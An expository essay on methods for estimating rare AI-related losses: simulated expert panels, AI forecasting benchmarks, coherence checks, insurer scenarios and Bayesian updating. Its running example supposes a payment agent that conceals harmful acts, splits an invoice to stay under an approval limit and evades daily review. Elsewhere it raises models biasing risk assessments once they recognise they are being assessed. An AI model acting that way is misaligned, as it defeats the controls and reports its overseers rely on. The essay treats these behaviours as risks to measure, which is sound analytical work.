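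The models didn't seem to be reciting published scores. When the researchers asked for scores on one benchmark, Cybench, without supplying any evidence, the errors were about three to four times larger. But predicting a benchmark score is much easier than estimating how likely a rare failure is, because the panel for Cybench could see 19 comparable results. On another benchmark, CyberGym, the estimates were least accurate when the hidden agent was better than every agent in the evidence. This will often be true of a newly released agent.

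When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks to test sensitivity to evidence, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Negative values are unsurprising because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores. With all the information restored, the correlation rose to 0.97 and 0.92. Nearly all of the improvement came from identifying the agents, and describing the benchmark added very little. The models' estimates therefore depended on prior information about particular products. Much less of that information would be available for a question such as how often a new agent conceals a payment.

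Disagreement between human panels makes a language model's agreement with human experts harder to interpret. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in developing malware with AI's help, and their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one panel by an average of 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

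On the ransomware scenario, both models were close to the humans on most probabilities but not on counts. These are the median estimates for attackers whose AI can solve the hardest benchmark task:

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product of the two | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

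Changing the model changes the implied number of attacks by a factor of 19, because the two models' estimates use very different ceilings. The written reasons don't explain this difference, since both sets include the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

A question about ransoms revealed an ambiguity in the briefing. The briefing sheet listed the share of victims who pay as 30% and the average payment as $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000, but on each model four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, the average across all victims. After the researchers reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. With a human panel, the researchers would have had to reconvene the experts to find and fix such an ambiguity.

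The same question also produced something very like groupthink. One Opus 4.1 persona read the original wording as the humans did and estimated $575,000. After seeing the mediator's summary, it cut its estimate to $275,000 on the grounds that its first answer was an outlier. Anonymity doesn't prevent this, so an analyst should always keep the first-round answers.

### SaferAI's comparison with its human panel

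SaferAI's own simulated experts also did best on probabilities. Their estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, they were often lower, by up to 70%.

These differences compound when the risk model multiplies the factors together. If two factors are each 70% lower, the total is about one-eleventh as large. Even if the estimates for nine attack steps were each only 6% lower, the overall chance of success would be 43% lower. Murray and colleagues found that the human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

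Sonnet 4.5 estimated lower quantities than the human experts did, while Opus 4.1, from the same developer, estimated higher ones. Scaling up every simulated estimate would therefore move Opus 4.1's further from the experts'. An analyst would need a different correction for each model, and finding it would require the human panel that the analyst was trying to avoid.

The simulated experts also varied less than the humans, and their combined distribution had a thinner tail. The humans became more uncertain about extreme losses as they considered more capable AI, but the model's uncertainty showed no clear pattern. This is a serious weakness for estimating rare losses. In the duplicate-payment example, the result depended more on the 95% severity quantile than on any other judgement, and a panel that understates the tail will get that quantile wrong.

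Some estimates fell as AI became more capable, even though each capability level included all the abilities of the levels below it. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts put the risk with the best AI of October 2025 below the risk with no AI. One reason they gave was that AI might mislead attackers or get in their way, which is at least conceivable for skilled spies.

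But part of the fall came from the shape of the ranges. The baseline of 1 to 40 gangs, with 10 most likely, has a mean of 13.5 if those limits are treated as the minimum and maximum. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as its best guess but gives a symmetric range of 5 to 15, the mean drops to 10. The estimated number of gangs then falls by 26%, even though nobody has argued that AI deters criminals.

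The humans' estimates rose more smoothly, but the humans had seen all the benchmark tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give rising estimates. An analyst could also show the simulated experts all the levels at once and ask them to explain any drop from one level to the next.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which language models forecast catastrophes every week. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model runs its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The models have no personas and do not discuss their forecasts with each other. The dashboard takes the median of the forecasts from four leading models, which at launch were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

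The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the 10 September results for a question about an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, with AI as the immediate cause. The institute had asked its panel of human experts a similar question in May and June.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Median of four models | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
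| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Here the models gave higher estimates than the humans, the opposite of SaferAI's result. Their estimates also differed from each other. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

AIRO also examines how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecasts the top score on an index of AI capabilities six months ahead, then forecasts the risk again assuming the score reaches the 75th percentile of that forecast. Under this assumption, the estimated risk of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

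The dashboard also covers misalignment incidents, but only very large ones. One of its thresholds for cumulative harm is 100,000 deaths or $220bn in damage. The damage figure is 22,000 times the $10m loss in the payment-agent example, so a bank or developer would have to write its own questions about smaller failures.

### How accurate are AI forecasters?

AIRO would have been easy to dismiss in mid-2025, when professional forecasters were well ahead of AI systems in tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting website. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274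 bots did much worse than the team of the ten best, so adding more simulated forecasters doesn't necessarily help.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, provides a second line of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human side of the comparison is a snapshot from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the result, but its objection is fair. However, the Metaculus result supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on that snapshot.

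de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind on the subject. In 2025 the author, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, thought that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. By August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and general-purpose models are about six months behind them.

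### Why this doesn't settle rare or conditional questions

Ordinary forecasting scores barely register errors on rare events. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, a forecast of q adds an average penalty of:

(q − p)².

Forecasting 60% for an event with a true probability of 50% adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, where lower is better. Forecasting 1% for an event with a true probability of 0.1% adds only 0.000081, about 120 times less, although it overstates the risk tenfold. A system could therefore top a leaderboard based on this score while making errors that would ruin an estimate of a one-in-1,000-year loss.

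On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters also receive the current prediction market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, tested the scores of 527 forecasters, including the superforecaster median, and found none that reliably beat the price they were given. There is no such market price to guide an estimate of the chance that a payment agent evades its daily review.

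Most elicitation questions are also conditional, like SaferAI's questions about attackers whose AI can solve a particular task. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Specialists Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute is preparing a better test.

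Even a good conditional forecast may not show what effect a safeguard has. For example, companies that put strict payment limits on their agents might lose more money than others because they handle more of it. A forecast of losses "if the company has strict limits" would then be high, even though the limits reduce the risk. The institute is using the computer strategy game *Freeciv* to study the difference between conditional forecasts and causal effects, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

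Forecasts about AI itself have been poor, whoever made them. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress every year. Alexander's examples include their summer 2026 forecast of only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had over the previous 18 months, as they had in the 2022 tournament. Matching superforecasters is therefore less impressive on questions about AI agents than on questions about elections.

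### Shared errors, training data and circularity

Different personas on one model give similar estimates, so five of them do not amount to five experts. In the ransomware study, the first-round estimates of different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while those of the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the results by only two or three points.

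Applied to these figures, the earlier formula for correlated experts gives a rough estimate of how many independent experts the personas are equivalent to. If typical differences reflect the underlying spreads, the first-round answers of two personas on one model have a correlation of about 0.8, so five personas are equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts. After mediation, the correlation is about 0.99, and five personas are equivalent to about one expert.

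Using several models helps, and *Scalable Delphi* recommends treating disagreement between models as a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel. But the models have learned from much of the same text, and AIRO's four come from only two companies. An error that all the models share would look like agreement, as it would on a human panel.

Training data raises a related problem, since a model may repeat a published estimate instead of working one out. The two cyber studies in *Scalable Delphi* came out after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have learned the humans' answers. The researchers also repeated a 2019 study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, which may well have been in the training data. For 2050 with high warming, the models' medians were about half the human median, so they evidently hadn't copied it. Both cyber studies are now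 public, so they no longer provide a clean test of newer models. AIRO's models search the web and could find the expert surveys that the institute compares them with. Human experts read other people's estimates too, but an analyst can at least run a model with and without web access to see how much the answer changes.

Jackson and colleagues raise a concern about circularity, because the models making the estimates have the same kind of architecture as the systems being assessed. The problem is limited for misuse, where many of the inputs concern criminals, victims and defences. It is greater for misalignment, where the panel has to judge how often a language model would act against its instructions. If models share a blind spot about their own behaviour, the estimates will reflect it. Jackson and colleagues also warn that more capable models might recognise that they are taking part in a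 risk assessment and bias their answers.

An analyst could ask models from several developers about the same agent, once with its name and once without. If models rated their own developer's agents as safer only when they could see the name, that would reveal favouritism. The test wouldn't reveal a bias in favour of AI systems in general, so the analyst also needs outside evidence, such as logs of what agents have done.

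Because simulated panels are cheap to rerun, a developer who wants a low estimate could run one 20 times, with slightly different wording each time, and publish the lowest result. That would be hard to do with nine human specialists. The developer should therefore fix the models, prompts and evidence in advance and publish every run. A regulator could then repeat the exercise for a few dollars, which is an advantage over a human panel.

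Because human experts are scarce, Jackson and colleagues don't think these problems rule out simulated ones, but they favour combining the two. They add that policymakers may distrust an automated estimate even if it is as accurate as a human one. A sensible way to divide the work would be to have models estimate every input, then give the human panel the inputs on which the models disagree or that most affect the total. The humans should also check a random sample of the rest, because the models may agree on a wrong answer.

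### Using AI to challenge human estimates in banks

Some people in banking want to use AI more modestly, to look for evidence against an estimate that a human has already made. *Industrialising the challenge process* is a sponsored interview with Patrick Naim, one of the developers of the exposure, occurrence and impact method, and Nedim Baruh, who heads operational risk measurement at JPMorganChase. Naim's company, Elseware, is developing a system for this called TrustAgent, which he describes as more of a research framework than a product.

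Suppose a bank's experts estimate a 5% chance that a denial-of-service attack (one that floods a system with traffic) will disrupt services for more than four hours. An AI agent searches for surveys, datasets and reports that might contradict this estimate, and compares each source with the exact assumption. An alarming report of hundreds of attacks on banks, for example, may not include how many lasted over four hours. The agent then classifies each source as supporting the 5% estimate, contradicting it or irrelevant.

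Naim thinks that asking an AI for the number directly would give unstable results, because the same question can get different answers. Naim also argues that language models interpolate from existing knowledge and don't extrapolate beyond it. This looks doubtful as a general claim now that AI is solving open problems in mathematics, but it fits the CyberGym result, where the estimates were worst for agents better than any in the evidence.

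Baruh gives more practical reasons. Independent expert panels are hard to assemble, facilitators find it awkward to challenge experts in the room, and the bank's model validators may look at a scenario only once every year or two. An automated search could challenge an assumption during the workshop. Neither speaker offers evidence that this makes estimates more accurate.

The approach avoids several weaknesses of simulated panels. People can check the sources, but nobody can check why a model put the number of gangs at 175. The choice of model also matters less, because humans still set the estimate. But a search can find only what somebody has recorded, and companies often don't disclose agent failures. A system told to look for contradictions may also push every estimate in the same direction, so it should search for evidence both that the risk is higher and that it is lower.

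For the payment agent, the search should cover the developer's internal records as well as the web. Searching the test logs for payments just below the approval limit could uncover the split invoice before the meeting, even if the engineer had decided not to mention it. That invoice would be evidence against the head of payments' low estimate.

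## Checking estimates when the event has never happened

The head of payments thinks the payment agent will lose more than $10m once in 500 years, and the engineer thinks once in 20 years. Ten years without such a loss would do little to show whose estimate is better, and seed questions can test only how well the two judge other quantities.

Analysts can still look for signs that an estimate is wrong. They can check whether it fits the expert's other answers, test how much it depends on doubtful inputs, compare it with another panel's estimate, or give several institutions the same scenario and compare their answers. A wrong estimate can still pass all of these checks.

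### Do the estimates fit together?

Losses above $100m can't be more frequent than losses above $10m, and a failure this year can't be more likely than a failure this decade. If an expert's answers break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the rule doesn't show which.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that allows several checks for consistency. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause. These two estimates are consistent, since the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI can't exceed the chance of one from any cause.

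A stricter check is whether the experts' overall estimate equals the average of their estimates for slow and rapid progress, weighted by how likely each pace is. The middle column below repeats the human forecasts from the earlier comparison with AIRO.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
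| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Each middle figure lies between its neighbours, as it should. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the 2030 row would imply a (0.3 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08) = 24% chance of rapid progress. The 2050 row would imply 25% and the 2100 row 38%, but the three should match because they all concern the same progress by 2030.

This doesn't prove that any expert was inconsistent. Progress could also be intermediate, and medians need not satisfy a rule that every individual's answers satisfy. Analysts should therefore run these checks on each person's answers. The institute did so when it calculated AI's share of total catastrophic risk for each respondent before taking the median, which was 67% for rapid progress and about 30% for slow progress.

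Coherence is a weak test of accuracy. An expert who overestimated every frequency tenfold could still give answers that fit together perfectly.

### Would a plausible change reverse the decision?

Sensitivity analysis, used earlier to show how much the duplicate-payment loss depends on each judgement, is most useful when the analyst has a particular decision in mind. Suppose a company will accept one large loss from its agents in 50 years, and the invented misalignment chain gives an estimate of one in 100 years. The estimate would reach the company's limit if any single input doubled, or if the last three inputs were each only 26% higher, because 1.26³ is about 2.

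The analysis can therefore refute the claim that the agents are safely within the limit. It can't show that the original inputs were right, and it doesn't cover failures that the chain leaves out.

Comparing estimates under different assumptions can also show which disagreements matter. In the institute's survey, assuming rapid rather than slow AI progress multiplied the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by about 12 for 2030 and by five for 2050. The same change raised the forecast of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 by only about half, from $46bn to $70bn. A panel on catastrophes should therefore spend much more time discussing AI progress than a panel on fraud should.

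The choice of expert is another input to vary. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If variation here means variance, a range based on one typical expert would be about 30% too narrow, because its standard deviation would be √0.5, or 0.71, of the total.

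### Two panels that seem to disagree

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave catastrophic harm a mean probability of at least 10% for 18 of the risks, with the highest, 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

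These figures don't determine the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If 18 risks have exactly a 10% chance each and are independent, that chance is:

1 − 0.9^18 = 0.85, or 85%.

If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the catastrophes always happen together, the chance of at least one is also 10%. The researchers did not ask for this combined probability, but they expect the outcomes to be correlated. One of them, Peter Slattery, says competition between developers can intensify the other risks, according to MIT Sloan. Suppose there is a one in three chance of a reckless race, in which each of the 18 risks independently has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and no chance of a catastrophe otherwise. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 33%.

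The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100bn of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. Assuming such an event occurs, the experts gave a one in four chance that it happens by 2031, which implies:

0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16%.

This is only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the product. The institute's summary could also be read as giving a 25% chance by 2031 outright.

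At first sight, the two panels contradict each other. A million deaths can't be more likely than 50, yet the MIT panel gave a single risk a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, and the independent calculation gives 85% for all 18. But the panels answered different questions:

| | MIT study | Forecasting Research Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Financial damage | More than $100bn | At least $100bn |
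| Other harms that count | Seven areas, including democracy, civil rights and privacy | None |
| What experts judged | Harm from a type of risk over five years | One event |
| End of period | September 2030 | 2031 |
| Reported figure | Mean | Median |

**Intangible harms** mean that the estimates don't strictly contradict each other. A permanent authoritarian regime would count as catastrophic in the MIT study even if the takeover killed nobody. Concentration of power, which had an 18% chance of catastrophe, could easily reach the top level this way. To reconcile 21.5% with 16%, only about 6 percentage points would have to come from outcomes the institute's question excludes. Reconciling 85% with 16% would take nearly 70 points, which is much harder to believe.

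**Financial thresholds** also differ more than they appear to. The MIT researchers first set the catastrophic level at $10bn but raised it after a pilot because some risks already did more damage than that every year. This suggests that experts could add small losses together to reach the threshold. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21bn in 2025, and even the institute's slow-progress forecast implies a total of roughly $170bn from 2026 to 2030. AI would cause only part of this, but an MIT expert could reasonably have counted that part, whereas the institute's experts would have needed a single event.

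Means can be much higher than medians when a few people give very high answers. If nine experts say 3% and one says 73%, the mean is 10% and the median is 3%. The MIT experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe, so their medians were probably lower than their means, which anyone can check in the public data.

**Selection bias** may also have raised the MIT figures. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Of the 826 invitees the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer may be more worried than other experts. However, experts don't always give the highest estimates. In the institute's survey, superforecasters put the chance of the smaller event at 70%, experts at 62%, and the public at 35%.

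The answer format probably affected the estimates too. Someone with no opinion who divided 100 points evenly among the five levels would give catastrophe a 20% chance. Even assuming sensible safeguards, the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. Such a high minimum looks more like an effect of the scale than a considered view of each risk. The scale also had no level for losses between $10bn and $100bn, so an expert who expected a $50bn loss had to round it up or down.

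Problems with wording can go unnoticed even in careful surveys. In an earlier survey, the institute asked experts what share of its panel would choose each description of AI progress in 2030, but its report presented the answers as the probability of each description coming true, which is a different quantity. titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents had probably misread the question as well. The institute corrected the report, which now gives the average expert's forecast that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid", according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

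The MIT and institute results therefore don't strictly conflict, but together they are evidence against reading the MIT study as a finding that each of 18 risks has at least a 10% chance of killing a million people or causing a single $100bn disaster. The University of Queensland's public summary (2026) lists mass deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy as alternatives, so a reader who remembers only the deaths will misunderstand the estimates.

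The estimated risk of a million deaths is much lower when based on the institute's own figures. Its experts gave about 16% for 50 deaths or $100bn of damage, and 0.3% by 2030 for the death of a tenth of humanity. A straight line between these points on logarithmic scales gives about 1.5% for a million deaths. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that we may be able to learn something about larger losses from smaller, observable ones. But titotal warns that data on small events are an unreliable guide to extreme ones, so 1.5% is only a rough estimate.

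The best way to find out whether the panels really disagree is to ask each panel the other's question. If their answers still differ widely, they can't both be accurate, which is why Rae and Alexander treat agreement between experts as a precondition for accuracy. But agreement wouldn't prove the panels right, because panels can share errors as individual experts can.

### Giving several banks the same scenario

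Condamin and colleagues describe a pilot in which eight US banks used a common method to build and estimate the same scenarios. The banks then compared their results and the drivers behind them, such as exposure and impact. The aim was to supplement each bank's internal estimates, not replace them.

Comparing drivers can reveal disagreements that comparing totals would hide. Suppose two hypothetical banks estimate their losses from duplicate payments:

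| | Bank A | Bank B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software updates per year | 50 | 200 |
| Chance that an update sends a batch twice | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Value of a batch | $400m | $400m |
| Share the bank fails to recover | 5% | 12.5% |
| Expected loss per year | $1m | $1m |

The totals are identical, but B assumes that its updates are ten times safer. The banks do differ in their number of updates, but if they use similar software and tests, one of them probably has the failure rate wrong.

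The comparison can't show which failure rate is right. A common method also gives every institution the same model of the loss, which may hide a mistake in that model. A comparison for an AI agent would benefit from including at least one institution that builds its estimate differently, such as an outside evaluator that starts from the agent's controls.

### Asking insurers to price set disasters

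US insurers already estimate the cost of terrorist attacks that have never happened. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, insurers and the government share extreme losses. Every year the Treasury publishes a detailed scenario and asks insurers how much they would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. It gives the exact crash location and assumes that the cloud provider restores service within 168 hours.

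Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit propose a similar exercise for AI in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026). They point out that the terrorism program costs only $4m to $7m a year. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers in this market, and at least 90% of relevant insurers respond. Insurers also have actuaries and loss models that an ordinary expert panel lacks.

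A regulator could ask each insurer how much it would have to pay if an update to a popular AI model caused payment agents at 1,000 companies to make the same mistake on one afternoon. If each company lost $12m, as in the earlier example of 400 small payments, the total would be $12bn. Each insurer can see only its own customers, so it might consider its share manageable. Adding up the answers would show whether the industry could pay.

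However, the terrorism exercise estimates the cost of a hypothetical attack, not its likelihood. A similar exercise for AI agents could therefore refute a developer's claim that a failure would be cheap, but it couldn't show whether the failure happens once in 20 years or once in 500. An insurer that sells a policy also has to judge the frequency, and it loses money if it sets the price too low, whereas it loses nothing if its answer to a hypothetical question is wrong.

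*Dark Speculation*, an earlier theoretical paper by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), goes further. It proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that independent underwriters estimate their probability and cost. This presumably stops the people who imagined a disaster from also deciding how seriously to take it. The underwriters would still need evidence about frequency, and they currently have little. EconoFact reports that insurers often doubt their ability to cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable data on such losses.

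Agreement among hundreds of insurers might also be weaker evidence than it seems. If most of them used one company's model to estimate AI losses, their answers would largely reflect that model's assumptions. For terrorism losses, the risk analytics firm Moody's is developing a tool that assigns losses to the Treasury's categories.

AI disasters could also be global and set off further disasters, so they may not fit a scenario about one attack in one place. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit reply that many of the losses would still be familiar, such as those from a long cloud outage, whether or not AI caused it. They also point out that insuring against terrorism looked hopeless in 2001. These are reasonable grounds for a trial, particularly as the scenarios could be useful even if the loss estimates were poor. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast demand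 for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops, so even an exactly right forecast could have led to the wrong decision.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters can normally justify a probability with similar past cases or a reliable theory, but they have neither for extinction caused by AI. Car insurers, by contrast, have records of similar drivers. Astronomers have never recorded a giant asteroid impact, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small ones because they understand the physics.

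This leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers. They conclude that a government can't justify severe restrictions, such as a ban on openly released models, with a guess that people could reasonably reject.

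Narayanan and Kapoor don't think track records can settle the matter either. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another is identical but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. That number is so large mainly because they give the two forecasters different questions. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, including about 800 on events with a true probability below 1%, but that is still far too many for a panel.

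Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that a number communicates a view more clearly than a word such as "negligible". Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, thinks the exact number matters less than identifying what might precede a catastrophe and tracking how estimates change. In one of Hickman's examples, someone estimates the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If such an attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in 1,000.

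These numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one in 1,000 risk afterwards already gives one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. The mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said only that the risk was negligible. But correcting such a mistake makes an opinion more consistent without necessarily making it more accurate.

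Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is more sympathetic to the objection and worries that relaxing the standards of evidence for policy would do more to encourage bad ideas, such as vaccine bans, than good AI regulation. But science may be too slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and scientists took roughly another 80 years to reach a consensus. In AI, researchers found in a trial that early 2025 tools slowed programmers down. When the researchers studied tools from late 2025, some participants dropped out or changed their tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. The slowness of science is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't make the probabilities more reliable.

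The objection seems strong against a precise probability of extinction, but much weaker against an estimate for the payment agent. A company has records of payment errors and results from tests of the agent, and it understands its own controls fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Some inputs are still close to guesses, especially estimates of how often an agent would conceal a harmful act. But evidence too weak to support an estimate of 10% is also too weak to support a confident claim that the risk is negligible.

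### When a ranking is enough

Some decisions don't need an accurate probability. If every estimate is ten times too high, their order stays the same, and a company can still fund the most effective safeguard first. This works best for safeguards against the same failure, because an error in the failure's frequency affects them all equally. Comparing different failures is riskier. An analyst might overestimate ransomware losses by a factor of two and underestimate losses from misaligned agents by a factor of 50, which could easily reverse their order.

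The MIT study ranks risks but doesn't rank safeguards. Its five most severe risks have mean scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little. The experts also estimated each risk assuming "pragmatic" safeguards, which the researchers didn't specify. With these safeguards, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points, to 12% for dangerous capabilities (a 44% reduction) and to 7% for competition between developers (a 58% reduction). The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether a larger reduction means that a risk is easier to manage or only that it started higher.

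*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's public summary of the study, argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That argument holds only if the 10% is roughly right. But according to a footnote in the full study, 10% is a reference level for comparing risks, and small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. Even without such changes, the 95% confidence interval for false information includes 10%, running from 8.9% to 18.1%.

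Capital requirements, insurance premiums and limits on acceptable risk all need absolute numbers. So does a decision about whether a safeguard is worth buying at all, although a rough number may be enough. Suppose a large loss from the payment agent would cost $20m on average, and the company is considering two safeguards:

| Safeguard | Losses it prevents | Annual cost | Worth buying on its own if losses occur more often than |
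| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly limit on total spending | 80% | $50,000 | Once in 320 years |
| Extra review of the agent's logs | 30% | $100,000 | Once in 60 years |

The spending limit is the better choice at any frequency, because it prevents more losses for less money. To find the frequency at which it pays for itself, the company divides its cost by the loss it would prevent:

$50,000 / ($20m × 0.8) = 0.0031 a year, or once in 320 years.

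The spending limit is justified under the engineer's estimate of once in 20 years and the two colleagues' estimates of once in 100, but not under the head of payments' estimate of once in 500. Only the engineer's estimate is high enough to justify the log review. The company can therefore install the spending limit without settling exactly how often the agent will fail, and focus any further checks on whether large losses are as rare as the head of payments believes.

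## Updating estimates from incidents, near misses and tests

Once the payment agent is in use, the company collects evidence that its experts didn't have, such as months without a large loss, harmful acts that staff caught in time, and test results for the next model. The estimates should change as this evidence arrives, at a rate that depends on how sure the experts were to begin with.

### Combining judgement with a loss record

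Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, describe a bank facing a loss that happens on average once in 100 years. The bank has kept records for only two years and has already had one such loss, so its data alone give a frequency of once in two years. Banks often averaged the recorded rate with other estimates, using ad hoc weights. Shevchenko and Wüthrich recommended Bayesian updating, which derives the weights from probability theory, though in their experience banks rarely used it.

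The experts first describe the frequency with a probability distribution, called the prior. If events follow a Poisson distribution, the most convenient prior is a gamma distribution, which has a shape a and a weight of b years. Its mean is a/b. After k events in n years, the updated distribution is another gamma, with a mean of:

(a + k)/(b + n).

The prior counts as if the experts had already watched the system for *b* years and seen *a* events. In the bank's case, a prior mean of one event in 100 years, weighted as 50 years of observation, would become 1.5/52, or about one event in 35 years.

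Suppose the panel on the payment agent chooses a shape of 0.5 and a weight of 5 years. The mean is 0.5/5 = 0.1 large losses a year, or one every ten years. Three years without a loss would lower the mean to 0.5/8, or about 0.06, while one loss in that time would raise it to 1.5/8, or about 0.19. The prior's 90% range is wide, from about one loss in 2,500 years to one in 2.6 years, so both the head of payments and the engineer could accept it as a starting point.

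A prior with the same mean but a different weight changes at a very different speed:

| Weight of the prior | After three years without a loss | After one loss in three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.03 a year | 0.28 a year |
| 5 years | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 20 years | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100 years | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Experts would find it hard to name this weight directly. Shevchenko and Wüthrich instead ask for a best estimate and a range that has a two-thirds chance of containing the true rate. In their example, an estimate of 0.5 a year with a range of 0.25 to 0.75 gives a weight of about 7 years. Halving the width of the range would raise the weight to roughly 30 years. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, so their estimates change too slowly when the evidence contradicts them.

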